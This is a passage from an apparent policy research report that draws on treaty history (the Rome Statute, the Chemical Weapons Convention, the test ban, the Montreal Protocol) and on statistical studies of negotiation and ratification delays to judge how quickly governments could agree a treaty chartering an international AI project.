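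In 1989 Trinidad and Tobago asked the General Assembly to take up the idea again. It wanted a way to deal with drug traffickers, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC history*. The Cold War was ending, and this time the proposal made progress. In 1992 the Assembly asked the International Law Commission to draft a statute. The Security Council then set up temporary courts for crimes in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which gave governments a working model. Kirsch and Oosterveld also see the two courts as proof that governments now had the political will.

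The Commission delivered its draft in 1994, so negotiators started with a text, unlike the delegates at the sea conference. After a round of discussions in 1995, a preparatory committee met six times between March 1996 and April 1998, for 92 days including weekends. The final conference opened in Rome on 15 June 1998 and lasted five weeks. Together, the committee and the final conference took about 125 days, compared with more than 600 for the sea conference, counted the same way.

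The draft that reached Rome still had about 1,400 passages in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed on. Countries wanted the court to follow their own criminal procedures, and many worried about the cost. The most serious dispute was over whom the court could try. The United States wanted to protect its soldiers and officials from prosecution unless it had agreed to the court's jurisdiction. Most other governments wanted the court to be able to try anyone for crimes committed in a member country.

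Kirsch and the other officers prepared a compromise text for the last day, 17 July. India and the United States proposed changes, but most delegations voted not to consider them. The conference then adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. At the request of the United States, the conference kept no record of how each country voted, but the United States, China and Israel said publicly that they had voted against it.

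Delegates had also postponed the old argument about aggression by including the crime in the statute without defining it. Members agreed on a definition in 2010, eight years after the International Criminal Court came into being on 1 July 2002. If the delegates had insisted on defining the crime first, the court might have opened a decade late or not at all.

### What voting saved and what it cost

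The next table compares how delegates adopted the three treaties and when the United States, China and Russia joined.

| Treaty | How delegates adopted the text | In when the treaty took effect | Joined later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea Convention | Vote, after eight years of seeking consensus | None of the three | China (1996), Russia (1997) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Consensus | United States, China | Russia (1997) |
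| Rome Statute | Vote, on the last day of a five-week conference | None of the three | None |

The Rome conference could end on time because its rules allowed a vote, and the statute passed 120 to 7. Under a strict consensus rule, any of the seven opponents, including the United States and China, could have blocked it or held out for a much weaker court.

As a result, the United States, China, Russia and India all stayed out. The court generally cannot try crimes that their citizens commit at home unless the Security Council refers the case, and three of the four have a veto there. The United States has also worked against the court, imposing sanctions on its officials in 2020 and again in 2025. Still, more than 120 countries joined, and the court can try crimes committed on their territory without the great powers' approval.

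Voting on the law of the sea saved much less time. Delegates voted only after eight years of seeking consensus, and industrial countries then waited another twelve years for new mining rules. The vote did give governments a finished text that they could follow in the meantime. According to the United Nations article, states generally judge each other's conduct by the convention even if they have not joined it.

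A vote in 1985 might have produced a chemical weapons treaty seven years sooner. But the Soviet Union, which had one of the two largest stockpiles, would probably not have joined, and the United States would then have had little reason to destroy its own. The delay came mostly from disagreement between states, which a different voting rule would not have removed.

Voting is therefore more useful when a treaty can work without the states that lose the vote. A court can be useful in the countries that accept it, but a chartering treaty needs the countries that lead in AI. Negotiators could still safely outvote states without major AI projects, so voting might help a founding group that already includes the leading AI powers.

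### Do trade talks slow down for the same reasons?

Three treaties are too few to separate the effects of many participants, ambitious goals and persistent disagreements. There have been many more trade negotiations, so researchers can use them to test these causes statistically.

Moser and Rose used news reports to time the talks for 88 regional trade agreements dating from 1988 to 2009. They counted from the announcement that governments would negotiate to the announcement of a deal. The talks took 28 months on average.

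They analysed these times with a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying how long something takes to happen. For talks that have not yet finished, the model estimates the rate at which they finish at each moment:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the finishing rate after time t, and h₀(t) is a baseline rate shared by all the talks. Each x is a feature of the negotiation, such as the number of countries, and its β measures how much that feature speeds up the talks, or slows them down if β is negative.

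Doubling the number of countries in the talks cut the finishing rate by 36 per cent (β = −0.642 for the logarithm of the number of countries, and 2^−0.642 ≈ 0.64). Talks between countries in different regions finished at about half the rate of talks within one region. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished faster. Population size and existing trade between the countries made no measurable difference.

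This model gives a finishing rate 62 per cent lower for a negotiation among nine countries, the number of founders in Forethought's draft for an AGI project, than for one between two. If the rates stayed constant over time, the nine-country talks would take about 2.6 times as long. Going from nine countries to 150 would cut the rate by a further 84 per cent, but this is only a rough indication because it applies the model far beyond ordinary regional trade deals.

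Moser and Rose also point to global trade rounds. The first, in 1947, took six months with 23 participants. The round that began in 1964 took 37 months with 62 participants, and the one that began in 1986 took 91 months with 123. The time did not grow quite as consistently with the number of participants as they write, since a round with 38 participants took seven months and a later one with 26 took 22 months. The agendas also became much broader, so these few rounds cannot show how much of the delay came from the number of countries.

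### Distance and ambition

Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, tried to measure both the number of countries in a negotiation and what they were arguing about. They studied 198 trade negotiations since 1990, which took a median of about 21 months. The shortest, between India and Sri Lanka, took 26 days, and the longest, between Australia and South Korea, took almost 14 years.

The study estimated each country's opening position by checking its earlier trade agreements for 152 possible commitments on subjects such as services, investment and patents. It treated the strongest commitments a country had made as its opening position, and measured the distance between two countries as the difference between their opening positions. It measured a new agreement's ambition by the share of its commitments that went beyond what its members had accepted before.

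Comparing only finished talks could be misleading, because countries whose positions are very far apart may never start negotiating. Lechner and Wüthrich therefore estimated which countries would begin talks before estimating how long the talks would last. Countries with similar positions were more likely to start, but once talks were under way, the distance between positions had no statistically clear effect on how long they lasted.

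A later version of their analysis, with different variables, reversed that last result. Countries with completely different starting points took 145 days longer than countries an average distance apart. A finding that doesn't hold in both versions is weak evidence, although past trade agreements may also be a poor guide to what governments want now.

The evidence on ambition is somewhat better. In the 2016 version, democracies finished faster than autocracies when an agreement contained few new commitments, but this advantage disappeared once at least 19 per cent of the possible commitments were new to the members. In the later version, each extra ten percentage points of new commitments added about 279 days for democracies and had no clear effect on other countries. Lechner and Wüthrich's explanation is that voters may resist commitments whose effects they cannot predict.

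Some of their other estimates also bear on a chartering treaty:

- **First-time negotiators were slow.** Talks took about 64 per cent longer if at least one country was signing its first trade agreement of this kind. Every country would be new to chartering a governing AI.
- **Escape clauses went with faster talks.** Each step up a five-point scale of ways to suspend commitments went with talks about 11 per cent shorter. But an easy exit could defeat the purpose of a treaty that is supposed to stop countries from racing.
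- **Extra members mattered less than in the other study.** Each added country made talks about 2 per cent longer, so nine countries would take only 17 per cent longer than two.

That last figure is far below Moser and Rose's estimate that nine countries would take well over twice as long. The two studies use different agreements and assume different relationships between the number of countries and the time they take, and Lechner and Wüthrich also account for what the agreements contain. Both studies find that larger groups are slower, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

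### How much can trade talks say about security talks?

The three treaties fit these findings only in part. The sea conference had a huge number of participants and a very ambitious agenda, and it was slow, which is consistent with both studies. But about 160 states also took part at Rome, and they founded a new court in five weeks after two years of preparation. One likely reason for the difference is that the statistics cover trade agreements, which generally need the consent of every country involved, so no country can be outvoted.

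The number of countries negotiating the chemical weapons treaty stayed at about forty throughout the 1980s, but the pace of the talks changed sharply after 1987, when the Soviet Union moved towards the American position. The distance between positions appears to have mattered a great deal in these talks, although the trade data only weakly support such an effect. A count of past agreements could not have predicted the change, because it came from a new leadership in Moscow.

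Security talks also involve risks that trade talks mostly lack. If a country breaks a trade deal by raising a tariff, its partners can see this and raise their own. A country that secretly keeps chemical weapons might gain an advantage before anyone finds out. This may explain why enforcement was such a large obstacle in Geneva. In trade talks, by contrast, Lechner and Wüthrich found no clear link between the strength of an agreement's dispute system and the length of the negotiations. A secret AI project would be much more like hidden weapons than a raised tariff, so trade statistics probably understate how long governments would spend negotiating inspections.

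One result from the trade data may apply better to an AI treaty. Talks in which every country already belonged to the World Trade Organization took about twice as long as other talks, possibly because members can fall back on the organisation's existing rules if a new deal fails, and so can hold out for better terms. A government that expects to build the most powerful AI first would also have an attractive alternative to a treaty, so it too could hold out.

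## Why can a signed treaty wait years to take effect, and what shortens the wait?

A government that dislikes a treaty can still try to stop it after everyone else has agreed on the text. Its power to do so depends largely on which and how many countries must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Governments that like the treaty can also be slow, because most need legislative approval before they can ratify.

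### Counts, shares and lists

The simplest threshold is a plain count of ratifications, such as the 65 that the Chemical Weapons Convention required. No single state can block it, because another state can ratify instead. A weighted count also requires the ratifying states to account for a set share of the problem, such as emissions. Other treaties name the states that have to ratify, and some of these also require a minimum number of ratifications.

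| Treaty | What it requires before taking effect | Years from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Any 50 states | 3.5 |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change (1997) | 55 states, including industrialised countries with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 7.2 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 states with 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions | 0.9 |
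| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and any 40 others | 1.7 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force after 30.2 |

If a treaty needs ratification by states holding T per cent of a weighted count, any state or group holding more than 100 − T per cent can block it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, that meant more than 45 per cent. The United States, with 36.1 per cent, pulled out in 2001. Russia had 17.4 per cent, so if it also stayed out, the two would hold 53.5 per cent and block the protocol. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification of the protocol. Russia ratified it that November, and it took effect in February 2005. Nazarova (2022), in *Essays on International Environmental Agreements*,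 warns that environmental agreements that wait this long often come too late to solve the problem.

A chartering treaty could base its threshold for taking effect on shares of the world's AI computing power, as the Kyoto Protocol did with emissions. If one country had 60 per cent of that power (an invented figure), any threshold above 40 per cent would give it a veto. Governments would also have to agree on how to measure computing power, some of which is secret, whereas the Kyoto negotiators could use emissions from a past year.

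In an undergraduate paper, *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, Diallo (2014) checked which treaties require particular states or groups of states to join. Only one of 21 human rights treaties did, compared with all six trade treaties in the sample. Nearly all the security treaties with such a requirement dealt with nuclear weapons. Diallo attributes the requirements to states wanting protection from free riders, countries that benefit from others' restraint without accepting limits themselves. The sample is small, and Diallo admits that a few classifications were judgement calls. But it makes sense that a government would give up a weapon only if its rivals did too, and the same would probably apply to advanced AI.

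### The test ban and its 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Delegates negotiated it in Geneva from 1994 to 1996, and Diallo describes the threshold as their biggest dispute.

Britain, France and Russia wanted the treaty to take effect only after all five recognised nuclear powers and India, Pakistan and Israel had ratified it. Russia's ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, warned that a treaty in force without the key states could become "a caricature of itself". Japan and Australia preferred to require a set number of ratifications from any states, because naming a state would give it a veto. The United States proposed naming the nuclear powers but letting the states that had ratified meet later to change the conditions for entry into force. China, Russia, Britain and France rejected this proposal.

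Britain then suggested requiring ratification by every member of the Conference on Disarmament, which hosted the talks. This would have included the nuclear powers without singling anyone out. The proposal failed when the members could not agree on which new countries to admit. In June 1996 the chair, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a list of 44 states that took part in the conference's work and had nuclear reactors. The treaty would enter into force 180 days after the last of them ratified.

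India announced that month that it would not sign, and the final draft still kept India on the list. India then blocked consensus in Geneva. The General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3 despite India's objection to the text, but India could still block its entry into force.

By mid-November 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a Russian newspaper's summary of its status. Only 35 of the 44 named states were among them. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the other nine:

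- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

Each of these states can block the treaty and lose almost nothing, since it benefits from other countries' restraint while keeping its own legal freedom to test. It can also point to another holdout as its reason for waiting. Diallo reports that India and Pakistan each offered to ratify after the other, and Russia said it had revoked its ratification to match the position of the United States. Diallo also claims that the other holdouts would all follow if the United States ratified, but this seems too optimistic because India had its own objections to the treaty in 1996.

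The treaty provides no good way to break this deadlock. Its members can hold conferences to speed up ratification, but these conferences cannot shorten the list, because states can amend the treaty only after it enters into force.

A treaty that needs ratification by every state on a long list can fail to take effect even if nearly all of them are willing. Suppose each state has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying within five years and decides independently. The chance that 44 such states all ratify is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 per cent. For the nine founders in Forethought's draft treaty, it is 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent. Requiring only the United States and any seven of the other eight would raise this to about 90 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is invented, and real governments watch each other before deciding. Still, the example suggests that a treaty should require ratification only by the specific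 states it cannot do without.

The test ban treaty has probably had some effect without being in force. According to The Korea Times, countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than twelve of them in the past three decades. The treaty doesn't explain all of this decline, because the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing before 1996. The restraint is also fragile. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered new tests, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that none had followed by September 2026.

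International law gives a treaty only limited protection during such a wait. The Article 18 duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose also covers states that have ratified, but only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". After thirty years, a government could argue that this duty has lapsed. A test ban can partly work before it takes effect, because countries can choose not to test. A chartering treaty would depend much more on entering into force, since its purpose is to give an institution legal authority.

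### What slows ratification at home

Treaties between two countries are useful for studying delay because each effectively has a list of two named states that must both ratify it. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson 2011) covers 2,595 investment treaties that 176 states signed between 1959 and 2007. About half of investment treaties take effect within two years of signature, but 22 per cent of the sample were still not in force in 2007, including one that France and Chad had signed in 1960.

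Haftel and Thompson used a Cox model, the method Moser and Rose applied to trade talks, to estimate what affected how quickly treaties took effect. They scored each country's legal hurdles from zero, where the government needs no approval from the legislature, to three, where it needs more than a simple majority, as in the United States. For each treaty they used the higher of the two countries' scores, assuming the slower country determines when the treaty takes effect. The model predicted that almost all treaties with a score of zero would be in force within five years, compared with about half of those with a score of two, which means majorities in two chambers.

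Countries also ratified faster if they were allies, voted alike at the United Nations or had a good record of ratifying earlier treaties. Brazil had signed fourteen investment treaties and ratified none. American officials told Haftel and Thompson that they start talks only when they expect ratification, so a failure usually surprises them. For example, the US Senate quickly approved a 1992 investment treaty with Russia, but the Russian parliament never approved it.

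Investment treaties are similar enough to be useful for comparing legislatures, but they require much less of a country than a chartering treaty would. Haftel and Thompson expect more ambitious treaties to meet more resistance at home. They add that treaties with many members create other reasons for delay. A leader may sign for the credit, expecting someone else to block the treaty, or may hold out with others for better terms.

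States that sign a treaty quickly may still be slow to ratify it. In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz studied when 193 states signed and ratified 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. States with more diplomats at the United Nations were more likely to sign, but no more likely to ratify. For thirteen prominent treaties, they also counted the diplomats each state sent to the talks. Each extra diplomat raised the likelihood of signature by 1.5 to 5.3 per cent, depending on the model, but had no reliable effect on ratification.

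One explanation for the gap between signing and ratification is that diplomats become attached to a text they helped write and to the compromises they made with colleagues. They can persuade their own government to sign, but they have much less influence over legislators. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of countries that had signed a convention against terrorist financing rose from 42 to 131, but many of them were slow to ratify it. An AI emergency could produce a similar rush of signatures.

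Unlike Haftel and Thompson, Elsig and Milewicz found no clear effect from political constraints on a country's leader. This may be because they tracked each country separately, whereas the investment treaties that Haftel and Thompson studied had to wait for the slower of two countries. Elsig and Milewicz also did not test the size of the majority that a legislature requires, so their result does not contradict the finding on legal hurdles.

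The wait also varies with a treaty's subject. In *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, a paper for the research institute IIASA, Korula (1992) examined 61 environmental treaties adopted after 1972. She found that 30 European countries and the European Community took an average of 4.2 years from a treaty's adoption until it was in force for them. The average was 2.5 years for treaties on the atmosphere and 5.2 years for those on rivers and seas. Korula thinks this difference may reflect the greater attention that journalists, campaigners and scientists gave to the atmosphere.

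In Korula's data, countries whose citizens worried more about climate change ratified faster, but those whose citizens worried more about local drinking water ratified more slowly. These are simple correlations from about fifteen cases, so they can't show that public concern caused the difference. Korula's averages also have survivorship bias because they leave out treaties not yet in force, such as the Law of the Sea Convention, which was then ten years into a twelve-year wait.

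Disarmament treaties are probably the closest comparison for a treaty on dangerous technology. Onderco and Vignoli's *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (2025) used duration models to study how long states took to ratify such treaties between 1976 and 2020. States took longer to ratify treaties with strong obligations, and states with active rivals also took longer. Ratification was faster for treaties that had precise wording or delegated more authority to outside bodies. The evidence that alliances sped up ratification was weak.

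A chartering treaty would have very strong obligations, and its most important members might be rivals. It would also delegate a great deal of authority, but this may not shorten the wait. Disarmament treaties delegate tasks such as inspection, which a state may welcome because inspectors check on its rivals. It would be a stretch to conclude that states would also hurry to join a body that could govern them.

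### The Senate's two-thirds rule

The US Constitution allows the president to ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can stop it. The Senate also has no deadline to vote.

President Clinton signed the test ban in September 1996, on the first day he could. In October 1999, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, leaving it 19 votes short of the 67 it would have needed with all 100 voting. Opponents argued that other countries could cheat undetected and that the ban would make it harder to modernise American weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations counts only 22 treaties, including the test ban, that the Senate has defeated in a floor vote. That count leaves out treaties that never reached a vote, and presidents often avoid votes they expect to lose. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification of the test ban "immediately and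 aggressively" but never got it to a vote.

Presidents can also use an executive agreement, which binds the United States under international law without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Most American international agreements since the Second World War have taken this form. Some rest on the president's own powers or on an earlier treaty. Congress approves others, called congressional-executive agreements, through an ordinary law, which needs a simple majority in each house.

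The United States approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993. The Senate passed it 61 to 38, which would not have been enough for a treaty. Congress had also used this method for arms control in 1972. In May, President Nixon signed an interim agreement with the Soviet Union limiting nuclear missiles. Congress approved it by joint resolution in September, and it took effect in October.

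An agreement that relies on the president alone is the fastest to join but also the easiest to undo. Obama joined the Paris Agreement in September 2016 without asking the Senate, and Trump has since taken the United States out twice. Approval by two-thirds of the Senate does not fully prevent withdrawal, since George W. Bush left a missile defence treaty in 2002 that the Senate had approved. A law passed by Congress can make an agreement harder to leave. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without its approval or that of two-thirds of the Senate, although no court has ruled on whether Congress has that power.

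A president could not easily charter a governing AI alone. Congress controls the money, and American law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for agreements that limit the country's armaments in a militarily significant way. That requirement would probably cover an agreement restricting military AI. A congressional-executive agreement therefore looks like the most practical route, but senators who object to giving up sovereignty would have a strong argument that such a commitment should be made by treaty.

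### Starting with fewer states

Negotiators can shorten the wait by setting a low threshold and not requiring ratification by the states most likely to refuse. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed ratification by any 50 states, and it entered into force in January 2021 without any of the nuclear powers. According to Kommersant's *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026), 75 states have ratified it and another 26 have signed. None of the nine nuclear powers planned to attend its first review conference, due to open on 30 November 2026. Together these powers have about 12,200 warheads, and most of the nine are expected to add more.

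A treaty with a low threshold for taking effect may bind only states that had little to give up. Supporters of the prohibition treaty hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable. That goal allows for decades of slow progress, but a chartering treaty would probably not have that long.

The test ban might have done better if it had required only a set number of ratifications, from any states. Under the chemical weapons rule of 65 ratifications and a 180-day delay, it would have taken effect in about 2001, with Britain, France and Russia as members. The United States, China, India and Pakistan would have stayed outside, at least at first. Members could then have demanded inspections of each other while they tried to persuade the holdouts to join. It is less clear whether Russia would have ratified without a guarantee that the United States was also bound. The treaty's list of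 required states was meant to provide that guarantee.

### Applying a treaty before it is in force

The best-known case of provisional application, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, is older than the Vienna Convention's rule on the practice. In October 1947, 23 governments agreed to cut tariffs under the agreement. They expected a new International Trade Organization to take it over but did not want to wait for that organization. Eight of them, including the United States and Britain, began applying the agreement provisionally on 1 January 1948.

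The International Trade Organization never came into being because the US Congress would not approve its charter. The "provisional" General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lasted 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, and became the basis for most of the world's trade.

Provisional application was quick partly because governments had agreed to so little. They had to follow many of the trade rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, so old exceptions survived for decades, and any of them could leave on 60 days' notice. The loss of market access gives countries a reason to stay in a tariff agreement, but a country about to build the most powerful AI might have much less to lose by leaving an AI treaty.

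Provisional commitments can also bind a government more tightly than it expected. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia under the treaty to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that Russia had broken up. The case may make governments more careful about what they agree to apply before ratification.

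### Building the institution while waiting

States can also create a preparatory commission, a temporary body that hires staff and builds equipment before the treaty takes effect. The states that signed the test ban set one up in November 1996. The commission, based in Vienna, runs a network of sensors that monitors for nuclear explosions by measuring vibrations in the ground, sound in the air and sea, and radioactive particles.

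More than 90 per cent of the planned 337 facilities are ready, according to Chernenko's Kommersant interview with the commission's head, Robert Floyd, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*. Russia hosts 32 of them and completed the last in December 2023, shortly after it revoked its ratification. All states that have signed the treaty can use the facilities' data.

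The commission can only practise inspections, because the treaty allows real ones only once it is in force. In one exercise in Namibia, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries searched for evidence of a simulated nuclear test. A preparatory commission can save years of work building the final institution, but it lacks that institution's intended legal powers. It may even make ratification less urgent, since the United States and China already receive the monitoring data without ratifying.

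For a chartering treaty, a commission could prepare secure data centres, recruit staff and test ways to check how much computing power a country is using, so that the institution could start work almost as soon as the treaty took effect. The risk is that governments would pay for a very powerful AI facility before they had agreed on who would control it. If the treaty failed, the host government could seize the half-built AI project, a danger that a half-built network of earthquake sensors does not pose.

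### Could a governing body start provisionally?

Some international bodies have begun work with members that had not ratified their founding treaties. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the ocean floor, opened in November 1994. The United States took part as a provisional member until 1998, even though the Senate had not approved the Law of the Sea Convention. Intelsat, the model for Forethought's draft, also started under an interim agreement. But the Seabed Authority had no commercial mining to control in those years, so governments gave up little by joining provisionally.

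Governments have sometimes accepted much more intrusive powers under pressure. In September 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes, Syria agreed to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention immediately. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, two weeks before the convention took legal effect for Syria. But Syria was a weak state joining an established organisation, under threat from a much stronger state. Nobody could put similar pressure on the United States or China to obey a new AI authority.

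In ordinary times, governments tend to delay the parts of a treaty that transfer power, even when they apply the rest early. The European Union and Canada have provisionally applied most of their trade agreement since September 2017, but not its new investment court, which could order governments to pay compensation to companies. The court cannot start work until every EU member state has ratified the agreement.

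A chartering treaty would probably follow the same pattern. Governments could provisionally share information, pay into a budget and accept monitoring, because they could stop if ratification failed. It would be harder for them to take back control from a governing AI once it was running. If they kept an easy way to switch the AI off or leave the treaty, it would have little authority over a government that disagreed with it, but giving up that option would commit them permanently before their legislatures had approved the treaty.

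Legislatures might have to act early anyway, because in many of the founding countries in Forethought's draft, private companies would not have to obey its limits on AI training until a law required them to.

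## What made the Montreal Protocol and other fast treaties fast?

The Montreal Protocol, which limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, entered into force 25 months after the first negotiating session. Four other cases were as quick or quicker: the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty, a pair of conventions on nuclear accidents, and the Mine Ban Treaty. In most of these cases, the governments that joined had little to give up, and delegates started from an existing draft.

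### Before the ozone talks

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs rise to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans a few years later, but European governments rejected this approach. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market as a result, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

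Governments began talks on an ozone treaty in January 1982. Three years later they still could not agree on limits, so in March 1985 they adopted a framework convention, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to little more than research and cooperation. But at the Vienna meeting they also passed a resolution that let the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) start talks on a protocol, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*.

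Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the US Senate that satellites had missed it because their computers automatically rejected such low readings (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). He also recalled that most scientists still considered the hole an anomaly during the talks, and that it might have had natural causes. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger rather than a scientific one, because a "hole" alarmed the public as a gradual decline never had.

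The ozone hole therefore added urgency to a process that already had a mandate. The Montreal Protocol took 5.7 years to negotiate, counting from January 1982. The usual figure of nine months leaves out the earlier work.

### DuPont changes its position

Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated CFC production. The largest was DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s. It had resisted regulation for years, and in the early 1980s it stopped funding research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were available.

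In September 1986, three months before the talks opened, DuPont announced its support for a protocol to limit worldwide emissions. The company still saw no immediate danger at current levels, but it conceded that nobody could say how much growth was safe. It thought substitutes could be sold in large quantities within about five years if governments provided the incentives.

Maxwell and Briscoe think commercial interests were an important reason for this change. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors could make them. But there would be no market for them unless governments restricted CFCs. The company also feared that without a treaty it would face strict American rules that did not apply to its European rivals. Customers had only modest reasons to object, since CFCs were a small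 part of the cost of a refrigerator.

DuPont said it was simply following the science. Its own scientists had calculated in 1986 that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone, so the science was probably part of the reason. But science alone doesn't explain why European producers, who had access to the same research, held out longer.

### Nine months of talks

The formal talks opened in December 1986 and ended in Montreal on 16 September 1987. The main parties were the United States and the then twelve-member European Community. Benedick describes the Community as the chief opponent of controls and says his delegation once found an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

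Robert Reinstein, who negotiated several of the main articles for the United States, described the bargaining in an oral history published by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories. The Europeans wanted to limit only production, while the Americans wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports.

Whether the treaty limited consumption as well as production mattered because European companies exported about 40 per cent of their CFC output. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, uses 60 and exports 40. If a treaty only halves its production, the country can stop exporting and use all 50 remaining tonnes itself. If the treaty also halves its consumption, the country can use only 30 tonnes and has 20 left to export.

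Reinstein and a European official agreed over dinner and a lot of beer that the treaty would limit both. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it.

The American position nearly collapsed at home. In early 1987 several cabinet departments, led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, began to question the science and oppose deep cuts. According to documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the president's economic advisers estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. The advisers also favoured a further 30 per cent cut. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not "have the answers". Within days he had approved every option that the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency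 supported.

These estimates weaken the usual explanation for slow environmental treaties, which is that each country waits for others to bear the cost. Sunstein (2019) notes that for some nations, including the United States, acting on ozone was worthwhile even if no other country did. Such a government has less reason to hold out for concessions, although it still gains if others join.

Most developing countries stayed away from the talks. They used few CFCs, and the protocol gave them ten extra years to comply. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by 1999. They also agreed to a later freeze on three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

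### Trade with countries that stayed out

The negotiators still needed a way to stop countries from gaining by refusing to join. South Korea, for example, could have kept making cheap refrigerators with CFCs and sold them to countries whose own manufacturers had to use costlier substitutes. The protocol therefore banned trade in the chemicals with countries outside it and provided for restrictions on products that contained them. Delegates also agreed to study a ban on products, such as electronics, that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them. They never adopted one because experts found it impractical.

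Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considers the trade ban the main reason countries joined and complied. The threat was credible because a ban would benefit members by protecting their manufacturers from cheaper competitors and stopping production from moving abroad. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the ban.

UNEP's *Article 16* allowed the protocol to enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven ratifications covered two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The US Senate approved it unanimously. In March 1988, while other governments were still considering it, an international scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole. Days later DuPont said the treaty's 50 per cent cut was not enough and promised to stop making the most damaging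 CFCs, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported. The protocol took effect on schedule.

### Tighter limits without new ratifications

Negotiators could accept a fairly weak first agreement because they had also agreed on a quick way to strengthen it. The parties can change the size and timing of cuts through an "adjustment", which they adopt at one of their regular meetings:

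1. The protocol's secretariat sends the proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote, according to the text published by METI, Japan's industry ministry.
3. The UN, as depositary, notifies every party. The adjustment normally takes effect six months later and binds all parties, under the clause quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

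No legislature has to ratify an adjustment, because each country accepted the procedure when it joined. A country that objects can leave the protocol, but it would then face the trade restrictions.

Originally, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave large consumers considerable power. An amendment published by UNEP replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties. In practice, the parties have agreed on adjustments by consensus, but a country that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to compromise.

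The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most of these took effect for every party just under eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven meetings at which the parties have used the adjustment procedure.

Adjustments can change the limits only on chemicals that the protocol already controls. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments used both methods in London in June 1990. The adjustments replaced the 50 per cent cut in the CFCs already controlled with a complete phase-out by 2000, and took effect in about eight months. The amendment, which added more chemicals, took about 25 months to take effect.

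Richard Smith, who led the American team in London, attributes the protocol's success more to this process of revision than to the 1987 text. In *Climate Change Negotiations* (2010), he also stresses preparation. The United States had named its chief negotiator more than a year before the protocol was finished.

### A smaller ban on nuclear tests

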